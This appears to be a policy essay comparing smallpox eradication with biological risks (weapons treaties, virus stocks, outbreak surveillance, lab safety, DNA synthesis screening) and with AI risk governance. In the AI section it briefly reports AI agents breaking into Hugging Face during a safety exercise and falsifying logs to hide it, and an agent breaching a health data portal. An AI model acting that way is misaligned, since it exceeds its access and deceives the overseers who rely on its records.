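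Zelicoff also suspected that the Soviet strain was unusually deadly and could overcome the vaccine. Henderson rejected this. All seven survivors had been vaccinated only once, in childhood, and five were 24 or older, by which age the protection had largely faded. The first patient recovered so quickly that she left town to get married four days after falling ill. Popov, who had worked in the programme, thought the severity of the fatal cases pointed to a weapon. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, would not rule out a dangerous strain, though he noted that ordinary vaccine had helped to stop the outbreak. There were only ten cases, too few to settle the question.

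Soviet health workers ended the Aralsk outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. The government wanted the disease gone whether or not its own army had introduced it, so its secrecy did not harm eradication.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits its members never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It created no inspectors and no organisation comparable to WHO. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

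The treaty could do little when anthrax spores escaped from a weapons facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The authorities denied any connection with weapons, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. In their comments on Aralsk, the American public health specialists Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover recalled that only official admissions, years later, settled the question.

Negotiations on a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members did not return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group. Its seven topics, listed in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), include compliance and verification, as well as the help with peaceful uses of biology that the treaty promises poorer countries. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues note that, without a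 protocol or a supporting institution, each member decides for itself what that promise requires.

By August 2026 the group was close to agreeing on a text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The treaty's secretariat counted 93.5% of the draft as agreed or nearly agreed. But the part on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover, so even full agreement would not lead to inspections. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The United Nations' *Session Program* scheduled the group's final session for 7–11 December 2026.

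### The last stocks of the virus

Eradication left the virus alive in laboratory freezers. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox in Birmingham, England. She worked in a university building where a laboratory was studying the virus. She died in September, and nobody is known to have died of smallpox since. An official inquiry blamed the laboratory, but how the virus reached her remains in dispute.

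Most laboratories had little use for the virus, and Parker's death showed that keeping it could be deadly. Over the next few years they destroyed their samples or sent them to one of the authorised centres. Alibek and Handelman say that WHO restricted the virus to four sites in 1980 and later to two, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, which Jahrling considered more secure. Vector has now held one of the world's two legal stocks of smallpox for three decades, and Alibek says it was developing a new smallpox weapon in 1987.

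According to WHO's page *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee supervises all research using the live virus and the safety and security inspections of both repositories. This is a small working example of verified restraint, meaning restraint that others can check. It covers only what the two governments have declared. Alibek places the army's stockpile at Zagorsk, where no WHO inspector went, and Jahrling complained in 2002 that Western scientists still had no access to Russia's military laboratories. Declarations can also be wrong by accident. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at a US government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

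The World Health Assembly has never managed to have the last stocks of smallpox virus destroyed. In 1996 it set a deadline of 30 June 1999, but in 1999 it postponed destruction to allow more research. It extended the delay in 2002 and failed to set a new date in 2011 or 2014. WHO (2019) reported that the Assembly would take up destruction again that year, but the Assembly did not order it. Early in 2024, members of WHO's Executive Board invited governments to consider whether and how the research should continue. WHO's *78th WHA Individual Statements* lists destruction among the progress reports on the May 2025 agenda, alongside laboratory safety and refugee health.

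Those who want the stocks destroyed point out that an accident can happen as long as any laboratory has the virus, and that every other country has to trust the two that hold it. American plans to genetically engineer the virus alarmed other governments in 2005, according to a briefing by the Third World Network, a campaign group. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the virus to be destroyed.

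The main argument for keeping the virus is that scientists need it to develop tests, vaccines and drugs in case smallpox returns. WHO's *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) adds the conditions that the research must benefit public health and that WHO's members must have access to the results. Such products have already been useful against mpox, since many countries used them in the recent outbreak. According to The Scientist, Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues argued in 2014 that more vaccine research was necessary because synthetic biology could re-create the virus. That possibility looked more real in 2018, when a Canadian team published its re-creation of horsepox, a related virus.

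Damon worked for one of the two institutions that hold the virus, but her premise is not in serious dispute. It weakens the cases for both destroying and keeping the stocks, because destroying them would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good, and a country able to re-create the virus would have less reason to store it. The US National Academies' *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox* show that a major American review in 2024 excluded destruction from its scope.

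Destruction of the remaining stocks would also be hard to verify. The United States and Russia could destroy every declared vial in front of witnesses, but neither could show that it had kept none elsewhere. Certification worked for the disease because a hidden chain of infection would have kept producing visible cases, whereas a vial can stay in a freezer for decades without infecting anyone.

### Visible work and hidden restraint

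Eradication was visible work that most governments wanted done. If a country hid its cases, its people went on suffering from the disease, and cases tended to appear in neighbouring countries. Disarmament required governments to give up something hidden that might give them an advantage. A country could keep a smallpox weapon without its neighbours seeing it, and without suffering from it unless there was an accident.

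Other countries' cooperation reduced what Barrett's last country gained from eliminating smallpox, but a modest payment could make up the difference. A smallpox weapon, however, becomes more valuable to the last country that has one as others comply, because they stop vaccinating and give up their own weapons. A donor would have to pay that country more and more to give up its weapon, and would have no way to tell whether it had done so.

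The Soviet Union did not have to choose between eradicating smallpox and developing it as a weapon. It gained from eradication, and its generals thought they gained from the weapon too. The first of the seven conditions, that no state gained from the disease surviving, held for the disease but not for the virus.

Distrust has also offset some of the savings from eradication. By 2002 the American government feared that Iraq, North Korea or others might hold the virus and decided to stockpile enough vaccine for its whole population.

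A government can forgo a weapon without verification when it sees little to gain from it. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. But the Soviet Union could not be sure that the Americans had stopped, and the treaty gave the Americans no way to prove it.

### Bostrom's case for stronger global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that today's arrangements between states may be unable to handle some dangers.

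1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world is governed differently. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over ten years.
2. The world is exposed for three reasons. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing serious harm. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
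3. Narrower remedies cannot cover every case. Other scientists will rediscover a secret, controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere, and the threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die.
4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective policing within states and global governance strong enough to bind them, even when they have strong reasons to cheat.
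5. The world may have to build these powers in advance, because agreements can take decades and a danger may leave only days to respond.

Bostrom treats the first step as an open question. He also says that a world government could be captured by a pernicious ideology and become impossible to remove, and he does not try to weigh that risk against the benefits. A superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy his argument, so states would not have to set up a government by consent.

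In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Another reply is that the danger is real but states don't need a sovereign above them, only the ability to catch each other cheating and punish it.

Suppose a government gains G if it breaks a rule undetected, loses L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. If G is 10 and L is 30, cheating is worthwhile only if p is below 25%. Inspectors can raise p without the power to give orders, and other states can impose the loss by rearming, cutting off trade or ending the agreement. Bostrom himself credits treaties with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine states, and accepts that better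 surveillance could make arms cuts easier to verify.

The reply is weakest where cheating could win outright, as in Bostrom's example of a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. If G is 1,000 instead of 10, the chance of being caught must be above 97% to deter a government. The reply also fails against individuals who do not care what they lose. And someone has to impose the loss, a job each state would rather leave to others.

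Smallpox does not support Bostrom's first step. The Soviet weapon took decades of work and a very large organisation, nobody used it in war, and a vaccine existed. It was also far from decisive, since the Soviet Union already had nuclear missiles that could destroy the same cities. The first step would look stronger if small groups could do what once took a state. Lawrence Gostin and members of the National Academies committee write in Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology* that undergraduates can now study the synthesis of viral genomes, a topic for Nobel laureates two decades ago. Studying a technique is far from making a weapon with it, but the trend is in the direction that worries Bostrom.

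The history does support the second step, at least for states. A government that sponsored the smallpox eradication campaign also broke a treaty through its work on the same virus, and no international mechanism stopped it.

The third and fourth steps are harder to judge because nobody tried inspections, the obvious remedy. The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union without verification, but that is little evidence of how a treaty with inspectors would have worked. Inspectors might have struggled, since Biopreparat had a genuine cover as a pharmaceutical agency and the same institute can work on vaccines and weapons. But p does not depend on inspectors alone. Thousands of people knew about the programme, and much of what is now known about it comes from two of them, Alibek and Popov. They spoke out only after leaving, about two decades after their government had signed the treaty.

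The fifth step has the clearest support. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and its successor, Russia, is still a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature 54 years ago and still has no way to check whether its members are complying.

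## Which conditions could recur for biological risks

A secret weapons programme is the hardest biological problem to solve by agreement, because the government that runs it wants the pathogen. Three other dangers look more like smallpox, since hardly any government wants them: natural outbreaks that cross borders, laboratory accidents, and the misuse of genetic material that companies make to order. In each case, a single country, laboratory or company with weak safeguards can endanger everyone, and whether money and persuasion can strengthen those safeguards depends on why they are weak.

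### Why the slowest country to notice an outbreak matters most

The longer a country takes to notice an outbreak of a new disease, the more likely it is that travellers have already carried it abroad. Suppose an outbreak begins with one infection, the total doubles every week, and one infected person in 200 travels abroad while infectious. After three weeks there have been eight infections, and the chance that at least one of those people has taken the disease abroad is about 4%. After ten weeks there have been 1,024 infections, and the chance is over 99%. Good surveillance in other countries can catch some of the arrivals but can't make up for the seven-week delay.

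Surveillance is less strictly a weakest-link good than eradication, because a country with poor surveillance harms others only if an outbreak starts or spreads there. Improving the second-worst health service therefore helps even if the worst doesn't improve.

Assistance suits outbreak detection because a government that misses an outbreak loses its own people first. It usually wants to find outbreaks but lacks the laboratories, tests and trained staff. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in central and eastern Africa is a recent example. The Bundibugyo virus, which caused it, has no vaccine, no treatment and no quick, reliable test. It had already crossed a border when WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

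Governments have a stronger interest in finding outbreaks than in announcing them, because an announcement can lead other countries to restrict travel. In November 2021, several countries banned flights from southern Africa within days of scientists there reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Funding laboratories does not remove this disincentive to report.

### New rules and an unfinished annex

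The International Health Regulations, successors to the sanitary regulations of the smallpox years, require governments to report serious outbreaks and to maintain the capacity to detect them. Amendments meant to strengthen national capacities came into force in September 2025, according to a WHO statement that allAfrica published as *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. They bind every member that did not reject them in time, but the United States rejected them in July 2025. The countries that accepted them face the same difficulty as in the 1960s, because a legal duty to detect outbreaks does not provide poor countries with the laboratories they need to do so.

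The World Health Assembly also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, covering prevention, preparedness and response. Governments cannot sign it until they settle an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their target of finishing it for the May 2026 Assembly. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they made progress in November and now aim for May 2027.

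The main dispute is over what companies would owe in return for using the samples and sequences. After the July talks, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that richer countries wanted anonymous access to genetic sequences, without users having to sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Poorer countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving a vaccine made from it. The best argument for open access is that registration and contracts could delay scientists when a few weeks matter most.

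*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, lists other issues that were still open in September: the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the choice of laboratories and databases, and the body to which an advisory group would report. Delegates told Ramakrishnan that the mood was calm and that they saw no reason to rush.

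Once smallpox was gone, nobody could withhold the benefit from a country that had not paid, so eradication never raised a dispute over how to share it. In a pandemic, however, vaccine is scarce at first, and a government that sends doses abroad has fewer for its own voters.

Poorer countries also have evidence for their distrust. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that WHO and the World Bank set up, found that mpox vaccines took almost 24 months from the start of the outbreak to reach the affected low-income countries, according to ETV Bharat's *Global Watchdog GPMB Declares That Next Outbreak Is Inevitable* (2026). COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months, even though scientists had to invent them first. Vaccines that worked against mpox already existed, so the mpox delay was mostly a failure to buy and deliver doses.

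Some governments share virus samples without a treaty. Since late 2020, WHO's BioHub has collected 34 variants of four viruses from governments that volunteered them and has arranged 25 shipments to 13 laboratories, about five a year. This is a useful small-scale trial of voluntary sharing.

### Paying for preparedness

The Pandemic Fund, launched in 2022 by WHO, the World Bank and their partners, is the closest equivalent to the transfers that paid for smallpox eradication in the weakest countries. Its first three rounds of grants gave more than US$1.2 billion to 67 projects in 98 countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and training. WHO says the grants "catalysed" another US$11 billion, though governments might have spent some of that money anyway. One project covers 12 countries in the Western Pacific, and WHO (2026) introduced it jointly with the FAO and two development banks,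 including the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that international funding for preparedness fell short by about US$10.5 billion a year. The Fund's first three rounds of grants together cover about a tenth of one year's gap.

The Fund's response to Ebola shows how little it has in reserve. According to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026), the Fund's board made available up to US$220.6 million. About 80% of that, US$175.7 million, came from projects already running in nine affected or threatened countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and Kenya. Diverting the money was quick and probably sensible, but those countries had planned to spend it on preparing for later outbreaks.

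### The American withdrawal from WHO

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and it officially left on 22 January 2026. According to The Business Times' *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third* (2026), the American government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, accused WHO of insulting the United States, and WHO replied that "the reverse is true".

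When the United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed. It left owing about US$260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Argentina has also given notice that it will leave.

The departure weakens the budget power that funded the smallpox campaign in 1966, because a majority of poorer countries could make rich countries pay only while those countries remained members. Any proposal to raise compulsory dues now has to account for the possibility that members will leave.

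The financial damage was large. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* gives these figures:

- The United States had provided nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, and its decision left a gap of about US$600 million through the end of 2025.
- WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about 20%.
- WHO expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 in June 2026, with a 25% cut in the African region.

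It is less clear how badly this hurts WHO's emergency work. According to Swissinfo, the United States supplied 34% of WHO's funding for health emergencies in 2024–25. But WHO's emergencies chief, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said in 2025 that the United States was not a major donor to the yearly emergency appeal, and named the European Union, Saudi Arabia and Germany as major donors. The two statements may refer to different funds. WHO still cut its 2026 appeal by a third, to US$1 billion for 36 emergencies.

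Germany also cut its humanitarian aid by 47% in 2025, and Britain made a 15% cut to its pledge to the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2025 funding cuts affected 5,687 health facilities in 20 countries and territories in crisis, and 2,038 of the facilities suspended work. A doctor or nurse is most likely to see the first cases of a new disease at a local clinic.

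Health aid has not collapsed, however. Donors still pledged US$12.64 billion to the Global Fund in its eighth replenishment, though its board warned of gaps (allAfrica, *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*).

No single government has replaced the United States as a funder of WHO. China promised an additional US$500 million between 2025 and 2030, and Switzerland promised US$80 million for 2025–28. Spread evenly, these pledges come to about US$120 million a year, a fifth of the funding gap left by the US decision to quit. According to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), China now owes the largest compulsory dues of any member, but its voluntary contributions stayed low in 2025. The Gates Foundation, a private charity, has become the largest single funder.

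WHO closed most of the remaining funding gap by cutting its budget. In May 2026 its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 90% of the base budget for 2026–27 was funded.

### Could the smallpox pattern repeat for outbreaks?

Optimists point first to shared vulnerability. COVID-19 showed rich countries that a disease can reach them within weeks, and helping weaker health services costs far less than a pandemic. If a pandemic costs US$10 trillion and happens once in 50 years, the average loss is US$200 billion a year. Filling the whole US$10.5 billion gap would then be worthwhile if it reduced that loss by just over 5%.

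Outbreaks are also harder to hide than they were in 1967. WHO runs a system that searches public sources for signs of disease, and more than 110 countries use it. A separate network has helped a similar number of countries sequence pathogens.

The CSIS case study of smallpox argues that working through WHO let the United States attract other countries' money and operate in places that might have been hostile to it. It gave up those advantages when it left WHO in 2026, but would regain them if it rejoined, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s.

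Sceptics reply that outbreak surveillance needs money every year, with no end date. It also succeeds by preventing epidemics, so a finance minister can cut its budget and see no harm for years. The Monitoring Board found that international aid for pandemic preparedness had fallen to its 2009 level only six years after COVID-19 began.

The sceptics' other strong argument is that some governments distrust WHO. The American government no longer regards it as impartial, and Israel told the Executive Board that the organisation had become politicised.

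Today's rivals are also not competing to help other countries as the Cold War powers did. *Biotechnology And National Security*, a law-firm summary on Mondaq, describes growing American restrictions on investment, exports and data transfers involving Chinese biotechnology. Officials worry that China could cut off medicines or get ahead in research. A government that fears depending on its rival has less reason to welcome that rival's laboratories into a joint programme.

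The optimists are more convincing about participation. Nearly every government wants to know about outbreaks in its own territory, so a new campaign would not need to overcome many refusals like Ethiopia's. But the sceptics have the stronger case on money, because the smallpox staff struggled to raise a few million dollars even when they could tell donors that the work was nearly finished.

### Safe laboratories

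A laboratory accident can also start an outbreak, so the least careful laboratory determines the risk for everyone. In 2004, two people working at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, and the resulting outbreak included nine cases and one death.

Part of the problem is a lack of money for training and safe buildings, which donors could provide. But the same donors are increasing the number of places where an accident could happen. The Pandemic Fund pays for more laboratories, and under the PABS annex laboratories would send each other more samples. A country that can identify an unfamiliar virus in its own capital finds outbreaks sooner, but its scientists then have to handle that virus safely.

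Governments have more mixed motives on biological risks than they had on smallpox. None wants an accident, but many want the research that could cause one, for vaccines, prestige or defence, and precautions slow that research down. A government that has had an accident also has reason to conceal it, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax release in Sverdlovsk.

Safety is also hard to certify, because a careless laboratory can go many years without an escape. If the chance of a serious escape is 2% a year, a laboratory has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Fifty such laboratories have a 64% chance of at least one escape in a single year. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is safe, and inspectors would have to look at how the staff work. No international body has a general right to send inspectors into laboratories, but WHO inspects the two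 official smallpox collections with the consent of both host governments.

Governments mostly rely on national rules. A July 2026 US policy deems some research too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work (experiments that make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious) and research abroad that lacks proper oversight. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the world's biomedical research, said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting risks.

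Conditions on American research funding can influence foreign laboratories that want the money, but not those with other funders. Refusing to fund poorly supervised research does not improve the supervision.

Some of the weak places are in rich countries. Mondaq describes a laboratory in California, run by Chinese nationals without the required licences or safety oversight, where investigators found infectious agents and laboratory mice. If the American authorities can miss a laboratory in their own country, an international register would miss some as well.

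### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this service could also be dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the safeguards since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s and have had voluntary safeguards since 2009, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

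A company that screens DNA orders compares each one with known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company investigates the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who together have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, commit to a common screening protocol. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that several screening tools are free.

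One supplier of synthetic DNA that does not screen orders weakens the screening done by others, because a customer they refuse may be able to buy from it. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work". He adds that screening costs a company money even when the software is free, because staff have to investigate suspicious orders, some deliveries arrive late, and the company occasionally turns away a sale.

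DNA screening is not a pure weakest-link problem either, because it can reduce the risk even if some suppliers don't screen. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that screening by about 80% of commercial suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided buyers cannot tell who screens. By the same inequality as for cheating on a treaty, if the chance of being caught, p, is 80%, a buyer will not try to order dangerous DNA when the loss from being caught would be more than a quarter of the gain from succeeding.

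The estimate depends heavily on that proviso. It does not apply to a buyer who knows of a supplier that does not screen, and a government that tells scientists to use only certified suppliers has to identify them, which could help a buyer find one that does not screen. Some people also do not care about being caught.

Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets a target of more than 80% coverage by 2030 and also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If coverage were exactly 80% and 90% of that screening were effective, a random order would have a 72% chance of being screened effectively. Sentinel Bio is a biosecurity funder whose staff also produced the IFP strategy, so the two documents are not independent support for the coverage figure.

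### Rules for suppliers

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening, 15 months after its deadline. It replaced a 2024 framework that had also applied only to recipients of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains its main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

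- People and institutions with federal life science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines for making them, only from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) with a tool that a federal agency has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
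- Machines that make DNA inside a buyer's own laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

Private laboratories and companies without federal money can still buy from anyone. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also change the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version would have the Department of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California is considering its own law.

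There is plenty of goodwill. In June 2026, leaders of DNA companies joined Nobel laureates, security experts and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen also have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

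Goodwill and aid are poor ways to get a supplier to screen orders when it profits from not screening. Smallpox hurt the country that failed to control it, while the harm from a misused order would probably fall on people far from the supplier. Suppose a supplier earns 10 on each of 100 orders, and screening costs 1 an order. A payment of 100 would compensate it for screening. Now suppose all its competitors screen, and 20 more customers would each bring it one order to avoid the delays. It would earn 1,200 without screening but only 900 with it, because the new customers would not come, so the payment would have to rise to 300.

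Paying companies to screen would also reward those that had refused, and others might stop screening in order to be paid. Aid to a poor country fighting smallpox carried less of this risk, because a government that let the disease spread to attract aid would have harmed its own people.

Governments can instead make screening a condition of doing business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes related efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American rules on access to its market may spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would screen to keep their American customers. IFP found that a small number of companies and countries supply complex DNA, so a few governments could cover most of the market, whereas eradicating smallpox required action by 31 endemic countries. But a supplier that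 needs no customers in the regulated markets would remain outside the rules.

Gammack points out that screening software also becomes less reliable when AI can design unfamiliar sequences, because the software looks for resemblance to known threats. Sentinel Bio admits that screening may one day be less robust than it had hoped, and that it might then prioritize other measures. Sentinel Bio could not find anyone working full time on securing the machines that make DNA in buyers' own laboratories.

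### How the conditions compare

The ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| Condition | Natural outbreaks | Safe laboratories | Synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state gains from the danger | Holds, though reporting an outbreak can be costly | Partly, because states want the research | Partly, because suppliers can profit from not screening |
| The weakest lack means more than will | Mostly holds | Partly | Fails for suppliers that choose not to screen |
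| Rich states gain enough to pay | Holds, but they are cutting aid | Holds | Holds, but payment is a poor remedy |
| Rival powers each have a reason to sponsor the work | Partly, but the United States has left WHO | Fails | Fails so far, since each government makes its own rules |
| Success can be seen and certified | Partly, because outbreaks are visible but readiness is less so | Fails | Partly, because inspectors can test suppliers but cannot find every sale |
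| A neutral body can coordinate and take the credit | Partly, through a smaller WHO | Fails, apart from the smallpox collections | Partly, through an industry group with no power over outsiders |
| A cheap, proven tool exists | Partly, because some diseases have no vaccine or quick test | Partly, because safe practice is well known but expensive | Partly, because AI may make screening less reliable |

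Outbreak detection is the closest match to smallpox eradication. The countries with the weakest detection mostly want help, and a modest sum can buy useful improvements. But it lacks steady funding, which none of the listed conditions guarantees. Smallpox donors could stop paying in 1980, but nobody can promise Pandemic Fund donors a similar end date.

Screening may be achievable if a few governments with large markets write binding rules for companies. That would still be cooperation without a world government, but it would rely much more on coercion, through national law, than smallpox eradication did. Laboratory safety has the fewest favourable conditions, because it is hard to tell which laboratories are dangerous and governments have reasons to keep that information hidden.

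Better outbreak detection would also limit the damage if laboratory safety or screening failed. Gostin and his co-authors argue in Think Global Health that if smallpox could come from more places than the two official collections, surveillance has to cover more places. Clinics can report an unusual rash without knowing whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or DNA ordered from a supplier.

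## Which conditions could recur for AI risks

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are more like suppliers of synthetic DNA than like countries with smallpox. They profit from the activity that creates the danger, and much of the harm could fall on other people. Governments also want the technology for its economic and military value.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how harm can spread from one organisation to another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The agents ran on models made by OpenAI, a leading American AI company. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Other AI companies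 could not have prevented either breach, however careful they were.

### Which AI safety goods depend on the weakest link

How hard it is to cooperate on AI may depend on whether one actor or several determine the outcome, according to a summary of research on collective action in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to answer this question using the categories in Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2010).

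AI Impacts compared finding ways to control very capable AI to defending the Earth against asteroids. Both are best-shot goods, because one country's success could protect everyone. AI Impacts classed avoiding an AI race, and not seizing the benefits for one country, as "mutual restraint", the category in which Barrett had placed nuclear non-proliferation.

Barrett's examples of weakest-link goods include eradicating diseases and securing nuclear materials, but AI Impacts did not class any AI problem as weakest-link. It was considering a future in which governments ran AI development and the first superintelligent system might give its owners the power to shape the world. But if several developers have dangerous systems, and an accident at any one of them could harm everyone, safety depends most on the least careful developer.

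Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a sixth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.4%. If the first five halve their risk, it falls to 12.2%. If only the sixth halves its risk, it falls to 9.7%. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore close to a weakest-link good, though improvements by the safer developers still help a little.

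| Goal | Whose effort decides it | Type of good | What cooperation must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe from any capable developer | Mostly the least careful developer | Close to weakest-link | Raise the lowest standard of care |
| A technical method for keeping AI under control | The most successful research group | Close to best-shot | Pay for research and share the result |
| A slower race | Every leading state and company | Mutual restraint | Stop each one gaining by breaking away |

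Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that AI safety has several layers, including technical tools, scientific knowledge and institutions, rather than being a single good. They also point out that safety research often improves what AI systems can do. A government may therefore keep a safety tool secret to protect its lead, even though sharing it would make everyone safer. The two-pronged needle didn't raise this problem because it gave no country an advantage.

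Inventing the smallpox vaccine was a best-shot good, because one success was enough for everyone. Delivering it was a weakest-link good, because eradication depended on the countries least able to stop the disease. A method of controlling AI would probably be the same. Even if it were shared freely, it would protect people only if developers used it.

### Why a race is harder to stop than a disease

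A country that let smallpox circulate harmed itself, but one that breaks an agreement to slow AI development may get ahead. Whether a country wants to break the agreement depends on how dangerous it thinks an AI race is.

Suppose two states each choose between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 13 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. Each state that races also adds a small chance of a disaster in which both lose 100.

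| Chance of disaster added by each racing state | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 each | Racer gets 11, other gets −2 | 1 each |
| 4% | 10 each | Racer gets 9, other gets −4 | −3 each |
| 6% | 10 each | Racer gets 7, other gets −6 | −7 each |

At 2% this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 1 instead of the 10 they would get if both held back. At 4% it becomes a coordination game like Barrett's, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. At 6% each holds back even if the other races. With these numbers, the game changes at 3% and again at 5%.

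So the same two states might need enforcement, reassurance or nothing, depending on the size of the risk. But each acts on its own estimate of the risk, and their estimates may differ. If one state puts the risk at 6% and the other at 2%, the first holds back and the second races. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, and says the actors most worried about it, such as the American and British governments, would probably have to lead any joint safety research.

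Assurance also has limits. At 4%, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the other is racing in secret, and at 3.5%, less than a 25% chance. Moderately worried governments therefore need much better evidence about each other than very worried ones.

### What states and companies gain from AI

Both leading AI powers expect to gain from having the most capable AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At a November 2026 summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

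Companies have a similar incentive. Blomquist and colleagues explain that a company is likely to do too little about safety because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that developers would like others to bear the cost of safety, and that shareholders may press them to cut corners.

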